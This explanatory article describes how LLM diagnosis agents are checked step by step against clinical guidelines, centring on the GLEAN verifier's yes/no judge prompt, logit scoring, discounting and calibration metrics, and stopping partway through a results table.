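# Checking AI Diagnosis Agents Step by Step Against Clinical Guidelines

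## Diagnosis agents, clinical guidelines and the idea of checking each step

An AI diagnosis agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works through a patient's case in steps. It starts from a complaint, requests examinations, reads the results and names a disease. Researchers mostly run such agents on stored hospital records and usually grade them by comparing the disease they name with the diagnosis in the record. A newer approach adds a second language model, the judge. After each step, the judge receives the patient's data, the agent's reasoning and a clinical guideline, and decides whether the step is sound. A judge used this way, or a model trained for the task, is called a step verifier. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have only begun to show how far its decisions can be trusted and which errors it misses.

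### One patient, four steps

The vocabulary is easier to follow with an invented example, in which a 62-year-old man comes to an emergency department with pain in the lower left abdomen and a diagnosis agent handles his case.

| Step | Observation | Rationale | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | History: two days of steady pain, constipation, no earlier operations | Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon) is likely; a kidney stone or a blocked bowel would also fit | Request a physical examination |
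| 2 | Examination: tender in the lower left abdomen, temperature 38.1 °C | Tenderness and fever suggest inflammation; a stone is now less likely | Order blood tests for inflammation and kidney function |
| 3 | Blood tests: white cells and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) both high, kidney function normal | There is inflammation, but its source is still uncertain; the kidneys can cope with contrast dye | Order a CT scan of the abdomen |
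| 4 | CT scan: thickened colon wall, inflamed fat around it, no abscess, no perforation | The scan fits diverticulitis without complications | Diagnose acute uncomplicated diverticulitis |

An observation is the new information that reaches the agent, and an action is what the agent does next. The rationale is the agent's written reasoning from the observation to the action. Each row is one step, and the four rows together are the trajectory. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) write a trajectory as a series of pairs, (o₁, a₁) to (o_T, a_T), where o is an observation, a is an action and T is the number of steps, which is 4 here. The differential diagnosis is the set of conditions the agent still considers possible. In this example, it shrinks from three candidates to one.

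At row 1, the agent does not yet have the CT result, so a fair verdict on that row must be based only on the information available at that point, even if the answer looks obvious by row 4.

### What a guideline recommends, and when

A clinical guideline is a document from an expert body, such as a society of surgeons, that recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition. Most of the recommendations are conditional. For the man above, the relevant one might be that if a patient has pain and tenderness in the lower left abdomen and blood tests show inflammation, doctors should use a CT scan to confirm the diagnosis and look for complications. A single different fact about the patient can change the recommendation. For example, doctors who suspect appendicitis in a pregnant woman usually begin with ultrasound, because a CT scan would expose the fetus to radiation.

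Some guideline recommendations are much firmer than others. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) uses guidelines for four common causes of abdominal pain: appendicitis, diverticulitis, pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) and cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder). All of these guidelines treat the physical examination as essential, preferably as the first action. They are also specific enough that the researchers could define the categories of blood test a doctor needs for each disease, such as pancreas enzymes for pancreatitis. The guidelines are looser on imaging, where they describe the strengths and weaknesses of each kind of scan for the disease and the patient's condition, and practice varies.

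A step is guideline-consistent if it is in line with what the judge's guideline recommends at that point in the diagnosis. Ordering a CT scan is guideline-consistent in row 3 of the table, but the same order would be doubtful in row 1, before anyone has examined the patient's abdomen. To assess an action, a judge therefore also needs the trajectory up to that point. Even then, its verdict can be misleading if the guideline is outdated or covers the wrong disease, however faithfully the judge applies it.

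### Why checking the final diagnosis is not enough

Outcome checking assesses only the end of the trajectory. One test case in *MedGuideX* (2026), a paper on teaching guideline logic to language models, is typical. The model receives a patient's history, examination, blood results and CT report all at once, and must give a single diagnosis. A judge then compares the answer with the reference, "acute appendicitis", and counts a match as correct. This method requires few resources and is fairly objective.

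It also gives full marks to a lucky guess. Suppose the agent had named diverticulitis straight after row 1. The diagnosis would be right, but nobody would have examined the man or checked whether his colon had perforated. Clinicians would call this premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence supports it. They would also count several omissions, meaning tests or safety checks that the patient needed and did not get. The next man with the same story might have a leaking aortic aneurysm, and diagnosing him the same way could kill him. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examines such unsafe routes to correct answers.

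A more basic difficulty is that outcome checking needs the correct diagnosis, which a hospital record contains only after the patient has been treated and discharged. Zhang and colleagues want a verifier to flag mistakes before anyone acts on them, so it cannot wait for the discharge diagnosis. A step check needs only a guideline and the data gathered so far, so it can run while there is still time to order a missing test. GLEAN, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, has a judge make this kind of check at every step. Ruhrberg Estévez, Kather and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that benchmarks should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as final outputs.

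A clinical guideline is a better standard for judging an agent's steps than the record of what the patient's doctors did, because a guideline can, at least in principle, allow several routes while ruling out the bad ones. Good doctors differ in the steps they take. According to the supplement to the paper on MIRA, a 2026 diagnosis agent, several diagnostic pathways can lead to the same correct diagnosis, so the recorded steps are only one valid trajectory among many. Some blood values are in the record because the hospital runs a standard panel on everybody, and the choice between ultrasound and CT may have depended on which machine was free.

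Step checking also misses some errors, though. When an illness doesn't follow the textbook pattern, a careful agent can take defensible steps throughout and still reach the wrong diagnosis. Only checking the final diagnosis would reveal this, so researchers who can do both checks have good reason to.

### The hospital-record test of 2024

Much of this work goes back to the test environment that Hager and colleagues published in July 2024. Earlier tests of medical language models mostly used exam questions or short case descriptions that gave all the necessary facts at the start and listed answers to choose from. Hager and colleagues wanted to see whether a model could gather the facts itself.

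They took 2,400 real patients from MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. All had come to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain, and each had one of the four diseases listed above. At first, the agent received only the history of the present illness. It could then request a physical examination or particular blood tests and scans, and the environment returned the results from the record. The agent continued until it was confident enough to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

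The models tested were Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, and two of its derivatives, OASST and WizardLM. The rules on MIMIC data did not allow the researchers to send records to commercial models from OpenAI or Google. All three models did badly as agents, naming the right disease in 45.5% to 54.9% of cases. When given all the information at the start, they reached 58.8% to 67.8%, so a good part of the failure came from gathering evidence. Four hospital doctors did far better on 80 of the fully documented cases. The residents in Germany averaged 87.5%, and a more senior doctor in the United States scored 92.5%.

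The models did not consistently follow diagnostic guidelines. WizardLM requested a physical examination in only 63.9% of cases, compared with 87.7% for OASST and 98.1% for Llama 2 Chat. No model consistently ordered all the necessary categories of blood test. OASST asked for pancreas enzymes in 56.5% of the pancreatitis cases, which helps to explain why it diagnosed only 44.1% of them correctly. The models often reached a diagnosis without requesting any abdominal scan. Even when given a blood value with its normal range, WizardLM recognised a high value as high only 24.1% of the time. Hager and colleagues described the pattern as hasty decision-making, and most of it fits the definition of premature closure.

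Llama 2 Chat recommended removing the appendix for 97.5% of the appendicitis patients it had diagnosed correctly and who had in fact had that operation. The models did worse when the right treatment depended on complications. They rarely recommended removing part of the colon when diverticulitis had perforated it, or draining infected dead tissue in pancreatitis. They fell short most in patients with severe disease, but they also often left out routine care, such as antibiotics for appendicitis and the later colonoscopy that checks for colon cancer after diverticulitis.

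Hager and colleagues used lists to check whether at least one test from each category appeared somewhere in the trajectory, so they did not need a judge for this part. Such counting is transparent and hard to dispute, and it can find omissions. But somebody has to read the step to tell whether a CT order made sense when the agent gave it, or whether the rationale was sound.

These results come from models that are now several generations old, so they aren't a reliable guide to current agents. The environment is still in use, however. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) tests its agent on the same 2,400 patients, provides evidence only on request, and removes every field that might give away the diagnosis. GLEAN's experiments also build on the environment.

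### Diagnosis agents in late 2026

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) presents MIRA, an agent that works inside a sandboxed copy of a hospital's record system. MIRA questions a simulated patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs and schedules operations. On 311 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, it made the correct diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. The cases were real, but a second language model played the patient, based on the written history.

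*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, whose "orchestrator" runs a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask and which tests to order (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). In the version of the study that *Science* published on October 22, 2026, MAI-DxO solved 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians solved 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). This too was a simulation, and a study with hospital patients is still being planned.

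Agents have improved considerably since Llama 2. MIRA requested physical examinations more reliably than the board-certified physicians did (97.1% of cases versus 87.8%). But Ardic's review *Clinical AI agents* (2026) finds that the evidence for such systems still consists largely of technical validation, prototypes and conceptual work, with relatively little prospective testing in routine care. Simulations on old records are also limited to the tests that the patient's doctors ordered. If MIRA asks for any other test, the system can only reply that no result is available, so MIRA gets no credit even if the test was a good idea.

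Step checking is still useful as agents improve. An agent with MIRA's accuracy is wrong in about one case in eight, and the diagnosis alone does not show which cases are wrong. A physician who has seen seven good answers in a row may also check the eighth less carefully.

### Misses, false alarms and kappa

A verifier also makes errors, either by accepting a faulty step (a miss) or by rejecting an acceptable one (a false alarm). To count these errors, researchers need a reference, normally physicians' verdicts on the same steps. The invented counts below cover 100 steps.

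| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians call the step acceptable | 70 | 10 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Physicians call the step faulty | 8 (misses) | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The verifier and the physicians agree on 70 + 12 = 82 of the 100 steps, but the verifier missed 8 of the 20 faulty steps, or 40%. A verifier that accepted every step would agree with the physicians on 80 steps without catching any of the faulty ones.

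Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of accepting and rejecting:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, the verifier accepts 78% of steps and the physicians accept 80%, so by chance both would accept 0.78 × 0.80 = 62.4% of the steps and both would reject 0.22 × 0.20 = 4.4%. Adding these gives p_e = 0.668, so κ = (0.82 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level, which is the lazy verifier's score.

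The correction matters in practice. Ferber and colleagues had a physician and a language-model judge rate whether MIRA's simulated patient gave consistent answers when someone rephrased a question, and the two raters agreed 99.5% of the time. But the physician rated 99.4% of the answers consistent, so a judge that always answered "consistent" would have agreed with the physician almost as often. The simulated patient may well be excellent, but the agreement rate is very little evidence that the judge is reliable.

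Kappa does not distinguish between accepting a faulty step and rejecting an acceptable one, and this difference matters for patients. Suppose another verifier catches all 20 faulty steps in the example but also rejects 26 acceptable ones. Its kappa is about 0.45, practically the same as the first verifier's. In a clinic, the first verifier would let 8 faulty steps through, while the second would interrupt a physician 26 times unnecessarily.

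## The yes/no question GLEAN asks about each step

GLEAN checks each step by filling a patient's details into a prompt and sending it to the judge, which replies YES or NO. Zhang and colleagues print the prompt in an appendix to their paper. GLEAN calculates its confidence in the diagnosis from how strongly the judge favours one answer over the other. In the experiments, the judge was usually the same model as the agent, either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, both open models from Alibaba.

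### What the judge receives and must decide

The prompt gives the judge the role of a board-certified clinician and strict evaluator of guideline compliance. It contains:

- the prior steps of the trajectory
- the new observation in the current step
- the agent's rationale and action in that step
- one clinical guideline

When GLEAN uses several guidelines, it repeats the question for each one. The judge does not see later steps. Its task under the prompt is only to decide whether the current step is clinically appropriate and consistent with the guideline, given the information available up to then, not to assess the entire final diagnosis.

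The answer is YES only if the patient's information so far clearly supports the step and the step is consistent with the guideline. Any one of six faults makes the answer NO. The examples in this table are invented and use the 62-year-old man with pain in the lower left abdomen.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The agent cites blood in the stool, which nobody has reported |
| Premature | The agent diagnoses diverticulitis from the history alone |
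| Contradicts key facts | The agent rules out inflammation although C-reactive protein is high |
| Violates guideline recommendations | The agent orders a colonoscopy during the acute attack, although the guideline advises waiting several weeks |
| Skips required checks | The agent orders a CT scan with contrast dye before the kidney results are back, although the guideline requires them |
| Not justified as the next best step | The agent orders a plain X-ray although a CT scanner is free |

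Some of the faults overlap. For example, diagnosing diverticulitis from the history alone is premature and also skips the physical examination. This overlap is harmless because one fault is enough for a NO. The wording as a whole favours NO, and the prompt also instructs the judge to be "strict and conservative". A judge that follows these instructions should miss fewer faulty steps than one with a more neutral prompt, but raise more false alarms.

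The reply must be exactly one token. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one.

### Gaps in the wording

The problems below are inferred from the prompt's wording, since Zhang and colleagues did not test it clause by clause. A capable judge may avoid some of them.

GLEAN's judge answers two questions with a single token. If the answer is NO, a physician cannot tell whether the patient's data failed to support the step or the guideline advised against it, and so doesn't know whether to recheck the chart or the guideline. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) uses a judge prompt with separate output fields, including the share of assertions with no basis in the clinical facts and a completeness rating. Zhang and colleagues chose the single-token format to save output tokens, which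 is reasonable when the judge has to answer for every step and every guideline.

The last of the six faults conflicts with the prompt's closing question, which asks whether the step is appropriate and guideline-consistent. A guideline can allow several appropriate steps at the same moment, but only one can be the next best. Suppose a CT scan is the best choice for a patient and an ultrasound is a sound second choice that the guideline also permits. The ultrasound deserves a YES under the closing question and a NO under the list of faults. One could read the clause more mildly, as requiring the agent to give good reasons for its choice, but nothing in the prompt settles which reading is correct.

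The judge must also reply YES or NO when the guideline does not cover the step, or when the judge cannot tell. Missing patient facts can easily leave a step uncovered. *MedGuideX* treats a recommendation as a function Y = f(X), where X is a list of facts about the patient, such as age or kidney function, and Y is what the guideline prescribes. The CT scan recommendation described earlier applies to patients with tenderness and signs of inflammation in the blood. If the agent has only the history, both facts are missing and the function has no output. The judge might then reply YES because the guideline does not forbid the step, or NO because the guideline does not clearly support it.

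This problem hardly arises in some tasks where researchers have used the yes/no format. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) used it to check answers to exam-style questions, including medical ones. They explicitly assumed that every answer is unambiguously correct or incorrect. Diagnostic steps often don't fit that assumption.

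*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines ratings for which more than one answer is reasonable. Forcing a choice between Yes and No in these cases loses information that a Maybe option would preserve. In a test on toxic comments, the judge chosen by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than one chosen by a method that allowed for this ambiguity. But adding a third option may not be enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that judges under-use verdicts such as "conflicting" even when their instructions permit them.

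The judge also cannot check whether the observation itself is correct. The test environment of Hager and colleagues, which GLEAN's experiments use, returns only text. The agent gets the "findings" section of the radiologist's report for a scan, and the first value on record for a blood test. If an agent calls a high white cell count normal, the judge can detect the error, because the prompt contains both the count and the agent's remark. But it cannot detect that the radiologist overlooked an abscess or that the laboratory mixed up two samples. If the agent reasons sensibly from the wrong result, every step may still get a YES.

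### From one word to a score

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. GLEAN uses the probabilities of YES and NO at the start of the judge's reply:

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Suppose the judge gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.667. The verdict would be YES both here and if the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.01, although the second pair favors YES much more strongly. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses the same kind of ratio, points out that the bare verdict discards most of this information.

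The method derives from P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, in which a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was correct. Fanconi and van der Schaar used the YES/NO version, also for whole answers. Zhang and colleagues asked the question about each step and added the guideline.

Zhang and colleagues say that such ratings tend to be poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.667 does not mean that the step has a 67% chance of being sound. They could not calibrate the step scores individually because they knew only whether each trajectory ended in the right diagnosis, not whether each step was sound.

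GLEAN next converts the score into a logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

For a score of 0.667 the odds are 2 to 1, and the logit is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Other scores convert as follows.

| Score | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4.60 | −2.20 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

GLEAN adds up the logits over the trajectory, with positive logits counting for the agent's diagnosis and negative ones against it. Logits grow steeply as scores approach 0 or 1, so in a simple sum, one step with a score of 0.99 outweighs six steps with 0.667. A score of 0.50 adds nothing, so it works as a neutral answer even though the prompt does not offer one. But a score near 0.50 could mean that the guideline doesn't cover the step, that the evidence is unclear or that the step is only second-best, and there is no way to tell which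 from the score alone.

The formula ignores the probability that the judge gives to all other tokens. If YES had 0.02, NO had 0.01 and "The" had the remaining 0.97, the score would again be 0.667, even though there was only a 3% chance that the judge's next token would be YES or NO.

In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested small language models as judges that had to pick the better of two responses and reply with exactly one character. Three Qwen3 models began their replies with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. When the researchers took a verdict from the first token anyway, it favored the response shown first in about nine out of ten of those pairs, even after they swapped the order. In a separate check of four judges that did begin with a verdict, the text that followed reached the opposite conclusion in up to 5.5% of pairs.

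GLEAN's question has no order to swap, but a judge that is not ready to answer could have a similar fixed lean towards YES or NO. The percentages do not carry over to GLEAN, because how often a judge starts with a verdict depends heavily on the task. Qwen3-8B did so on every pair in one benchmark and on only about half in another. Zhang and colleagues do not report this rate for their judges, although it would be easy to measure.

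A smaller problem is that Zhang and colleagues read only the ten most likely first tokens. If the judge gives YES such a high probability that NO is not among the ten, P(NO) is unknown. Setting it to zero would give a score of 1 and an infinite logit, and the appendix does not explain how GLEAN avoids this. The formula in *Auditing the Judge* also adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express the same verdict, so "Yes" and "YES" count as the same answer.

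Letting the judge reason in writing before it answers would give it room to compare the step with the guideline, but the score would lose most of its gradation. In one test in *Cherry-pick Override*, a judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, and the probability of the verdict was at least 0.99998 in all 279 replies. The reasoning had already settled the answer, so the token probability did not reflect any earlier uncertainty.

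### A guideline chosen from the agent's own diagnosis

GLEAN selects the guideline only after the agent has finished. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracts the main diagnosis from the agent's final answer, and a keyword search looks for that diagnosis in the titles of a large guideline collection. If several titles match equally well, another model ranks them by similarity of meaning.

As a result, the judge may check early steps against a guideline for a disease that the agent hasn't named yet. After hearing the history, the agent in the earlier example was still considering diverticulitis, a kidney stone and a blocked bowel. Suppose it had asked for a urine test to look for blood, which would point to a stone. That request would be sensible, but a diverticulitis guideline may not mention it. The prompt restricts the judge to the information available at that step, yet the choice of guideline reveals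 how the trajectory ends.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate a related effect with a patient who has acute diverticulitis. The history fits the guideline well, but the physical examination findings do not match its description of tenderness and fever, and GLEAN's confidence drops to 0.5. It recovers after the blood tests and rises further after the CT scan. Examining the patient was surely right, so the drop reflects atypical findings more than a mistake by the agent. The step score therefore depends partly on how well the patient matches the named disease. This helps GLEAN predict whether the final diagnosis is correct, which is its purpose, but it makes a low score less useful to a physician looking for the faulty step.

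The greater danger is a wrong diagnosis, because GLEAN then retrieves the guideline for the wrong disease. If an agent diagnoses diverticulitis in a patient who has pancreatitis, the judge works with the diverticulitis guideline. That guideline may give no reason to test for pancreatic enzymes, so the judge can easily overlook the missing test that led to the error. Requests for a physical examination, general blood tests and a CT scan would fit either disease. The judge may have its best chance of catching the error at the final step, if the scan report clearly fails to support diverticulitis. Zhang and colleagues recognise this weakness, and for uncertain cases GLEAN also compares the steps with guidelines for competing diagnoses.

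GLEAN cannot retrieve a guideline until the agent has named a disease. It therefore cannot catch a missing test halfway through the trajectory, unless someone changes the retrieval to use the patient's complaint or the disease the agent most suspects at that point.

The quality of the collection is another concern. GLEAN draws on the public part of the EPFL LLM Team's *Clinical Guidelines*, a dataset from a Swiss university that was used to train the medical model Meditron. About 38,000 documents are public, and 33,058 of them (87%) come from WikiDoc, a crowdsourced medical reference site. According to the dataset's description, WikiDoc's oversight differs from the traditional rigour of clinical guidelines. Only three public sources have a title field: WikiDoc, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the Canadian Medical Association. If GLEAN searches that field as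 it stands, about 94% of the documents it can find are WikiDoc pages.

The collection is also a snapshot from August 2023. *MedGuideX* started from a collection based on the same corpus but filtered it before use, after finding many documents noisy, of low quality or nearly identical to others. Zhang and colleagues describe the guidelines as high-quality but caution that guidelines may contain flaws or be outdated.

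### Two invented steps, judged by hand

The first case is the hasty agent from the earlier example. In its first step, it diagnoses diverticulitis from the 62-year-old man's history alone and recommends antibiotics. GLEAN retrieves a guideline on diverticulitis, which calls for a physical examination and a CT scan to confirm the disease.

The answer here is NO because both conditions for a YES fail. The history makes diverticulitis plausible but does not clearly support it as a final diagnosis, so the step is premature, and it skips checks the guideline requires. A judge might give YES a probability of 0.03 and NO a probability of 0.95, for a score of 0.03 and a logit of about −3.5.

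The other case is harder. A 70-year-old woman has pain on the right side of her abdomen. Earlier steps found tenderness and fever, and the new observation is a high white cell count. The agent suspects an inflamed gallbladder (cholecystitis) but thinks right-sided diverticulitis is also possible, and it orders an ultrasound. The verdict depends on which disease the agent names at the end, because that decides which guideline the judge receives. In this example, the cholecystitis guideline recommends ultrasound as the first scan, while the diverticulitis guideline lists CT as the preferred scan and ultrasound as an acceptable alternative.

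| | Agent ends with cholecystitis | Agent ends with diverticulitis |
|---|---|---|
| Do the patient's data support the step? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the step consistent with the guideline? | Yes | Yes, as an alternative |
| Is it the next best step? | Yes | No, a CT scan would be better |
| P(YES) and P(NO), invented | 0.90 and 0.08 | 0.45 and 0.50 |
| Score | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Logit | 2.42 | −0.11 |

The patient, the agent's reasoning and the order are the same in both columns. Physicians might well disagree about the ultrasound too, but they could explain that they accept the evidence and would just have chosen a different scan. Nobody could infer that reason from a logit of −0.11.

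## How GLEAN combines the step scores, and how well it works

GLEAN combines the logits from all the steps, usually with several guidelines, into one probability that the agent's final diagnosis is right.

### Several guidelines and a discounted sum

In the main version, Zhang and colleagues retrieve three guidelines for each trajectory, so the judge gives twelve answers for a four-step trajectory. For each step, GLEAN keeps the minimum and the average of the three scores. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the minimum is 0.2 and the average is 0.63, with logits of −1.39 and 0.55. The average alone would count in the agent's favour, but the minimum reflects the low score from the third guideline.

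GLEAN then adds up the logits over the trajectory, with one total for the minimums and another for the averages. Earlier steps count for less:

S = β^(T−1) · logit(s₁) + … + β · logit(s_(T−1)) + logit(s_T)

T is the number of steps, and the discount β is 0.5. The last step counts in full, and each earlier step counts half as much as the one after it. The next table shows the calculation for four invented scores. It assumes a single guideline, so the minimum and the average are the same.

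| Step | Score | Logit | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Total | | | | 2.58 |

Now suppose the agent had requested a colonoscopy right after hearing the history, even though the procedure could perforate an inflamed colon, and the judge had scored this first step 0.05 instead of 0.8. The step's logit would drop to −2.94, but the discounted total would fall only from 2.58 to 2.04. Without the discount, the total would fall from 3.58 to −0.75. If the last step had scored 0.05 instead of the first, the discounted total would be −2.56.

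Zhang and colleagues use the total to estimate whether the final diagnosis is right. They give early steps less weight because the agent has little information at that point and the scores are noisy. If a CT scan clearly shows diverticulitis, the diagnosis is probably right even if the agent started badly. But the total isn't a reliable measure of whether the agent worked safely, because a good last step can offset a dangerous first step.

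The reason for adding logits at all comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. In terms of logits, the rule is a simple sum:

logit after step t = logit after step t−1 + ln( P(step t | diagnosis right) / P(step t | diagnosis wrong) )

Both probabilities on the right also take the earlier steps as given. Nobody can calculate them for free text, so GLEAN uses the judge's logit as a substitute. The exact rule would count every step in full, so the discount is a practical compromise.

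Zhang and colleagues tested the substitute on 5,000 partial trajectories. When the judge had a guideline, the log-odds of a right diagnosis rose with the undiscounted total in almost a straight line (R² = 0.943, where 1 would be a perfect line). Without one, the totals for right and wrong trajectories did not differ significantly. Discounts of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 gave R² values of about 0.94 to 0.95. These values come from lines fitted to groups of trajectories with similar totals, so they describe group averages and not how widely individual cases scatter.

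### From the total to a probability

A total of 2.58 is not yet a probability. GLEAN converts it with logistic regression:

P(diagnosis right) = σ(w₁ · S_min + w₂ · S_avg + b)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns a logit back into a probability. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b on 100 trajectories for which they knew whether the final diagnosis was right.

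Ordinary logistic regression picks the single best-fitting set of values. The Bayesian version starts by assuming the values are probably close to zero, draws 2,000 sets that are plausible given the data, and averages their predictions. With only 100 examples, many sets fit about equally well, and averaging over them helps prevent overconfidence.

If the two weights in the example add up to 1 and b is −0.5 (both invented values), the total of 2.58 becomes a probability of 89%, and 2.04 becomes 82%. The dangerous colonoscopy request therefore lowers the probability by seven percentage points.

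### Extra checks for uncertain cases

GLEAN runs extra checks, which Zhang and colleagues call active verification, when the probability p is too uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −p · log(p) − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The main test used an entropy threshold of 0.5, which selects every trajectory with a probability between about 20% and 80% if the logarithms are natural, or between about 11% and 89% if they are base 2. The paper does not give the base, so it is unclear whether the trajectory at 82% would get extra checks.

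In one check, called guideline expansion, the judge scores every step against one more guideline, the best match not yet used. The new score can lower a step's minimum but never raise it, though it can raise or lower the average.

The other is a differential check, which addresses steps that would fit several diseases equally well, such as a physical examination. The judge scores each step against two guidelines for competing diagnoses. GLEAN takes the higher of these two scores, s⁻, and corrects the original score s:

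s_corrected = σ( logit(s) − α · logit(s⁻) )

The factor α is 0.2. The table shows what happens to an original score of 0.90.

| Highest score with a competing guideline | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.93 |

With a larger α of 0.5, GLEAN was slightly better at ranking correct trajectories above incorrect ones, but its probabilities were less accurate, so Zhang and colleagues kept the milder correction.

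GLEAN's way of finding competing diagnoses would be hard to copy in a clinic. It picks two at random from a collection of similar diagnoses that the agent had produced for patients with the same disease, rather than asking a model for a differential diagnosis. If "the same disease" means the one in the hospital record, this step uses information that no doctor has when the patient arrives. It may also have made the test easier. The competing diagnoses are wrong when the agent is right, but when the agent is wrong, the collection probably includes the right diagnosis, so the judge may receive the guideline for the disease the patient really has.

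### The test and its four measures

The patients and the agent's workflow come from Hager and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used three of the four diseases (diverticulitis, cholecystitis and pancreatitis) and left out appendicitis, which the 2024 models had diagnosed best. They ran each Qwen model several times per patient, with some randomness in its replies, and collected 2,000 trajectories per model. Half of these ended in a wrong diagnosis.

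| Measure | Definition | Perfect | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random right trajectory gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | Average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 0 | 0.25, if half are wrong |
| Expected calibration error | Average gap between confidence and the share actually right, in groups of similar confidence | 0 | Can also be 0 |
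| Risk@0.5 | Share of wrong trajectories among the half with the highest confidence | Depends on the share of wrong trajectories | The overall share of wrong trajectories |

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. Calibration error measures whether the numbers themselves are right. To calculate it, researchers sort the trajectories into groups by confidence:

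ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of trajectories in group b and N is the total number. Suppose one group contains 40 of 100 trajectories and has an average confidence of 85%, but only 30 of the 40 (75%) are right. This group adds 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 to the error.

A verifier can easily get a low calibration error without being useful. If half the trajectories in a set were wrong, a verifier that gave every trajectory 50% would score a perfect 0. The measured error also shrinks as the sample grows, even if the true calibration stays the same, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

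The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. A confidence of 90% adds a squared error of 0.01 if the diagnosis is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* explains that an uninformative model scores 0.25 only when half the cases are positive.

Risk@0.5 is the easiest metric to misread because its lowest possible value depends on how many cases are right. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that if a fraction *a* of all cases is right and one keeps the most confident fraction *c*, even a perfect ranking can reach an accuracy of at most *a* / *c* when *c* is larger than *a*. Suppose 35 of 100 trajectories for some disease are right. Even a perfect verifier's top 50 must include 15 wrong ones, so its Risk@0.5 cannot fall below 0.30.

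Zhang and colleagues do not report the share of wrong trajectories for each disease, but it seems to vary a lot. On the larger model's pancreatitis cases, the medical reward model Med-PRM ranked trajectories better than chance, but its Risk@0.5 was 0.53, compared with 0.21 on cholecystitis. With extra checks, GLEAN had a Risk@0.5 of 0.28 on pancreatitis and 0.04 on diverticulitis, and much of that gap may come from differences in the share of wrong trajectories. Risk@0.5 is therefore useful for comparing verifiers on the same disease, but not for comparing results across diseases.

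### Results against other verifiers

Zhang and colleagues compared GLEAN with eight other methods. The most important ones for the comparison are:

- P(True), which asks the model once whether the final diagnosis is correct
- P(True) with the trajectory and the same retrieved guideline added to the prompt
- self-consistency, which runs the agent 16 times and measures how many runs agree with the diagnosis
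- an outcome reward model, trained on the same 100 labelled trajectories as GLEAN to recognise right diagnoses
- Med-PRM, which learned to score reasoning steps from medical exam questions

The results below are for Qwen3-30B, with the AUROC first and the Brier score second.

| Method | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.785 / 0.249 | 0.738 / 0.293 | 0.751 / 0.282 |
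| P(True) with trajectory and guideline | 0.858 / 0.192 | 0.790 / 0.271 | 0.859 / 0.184 |
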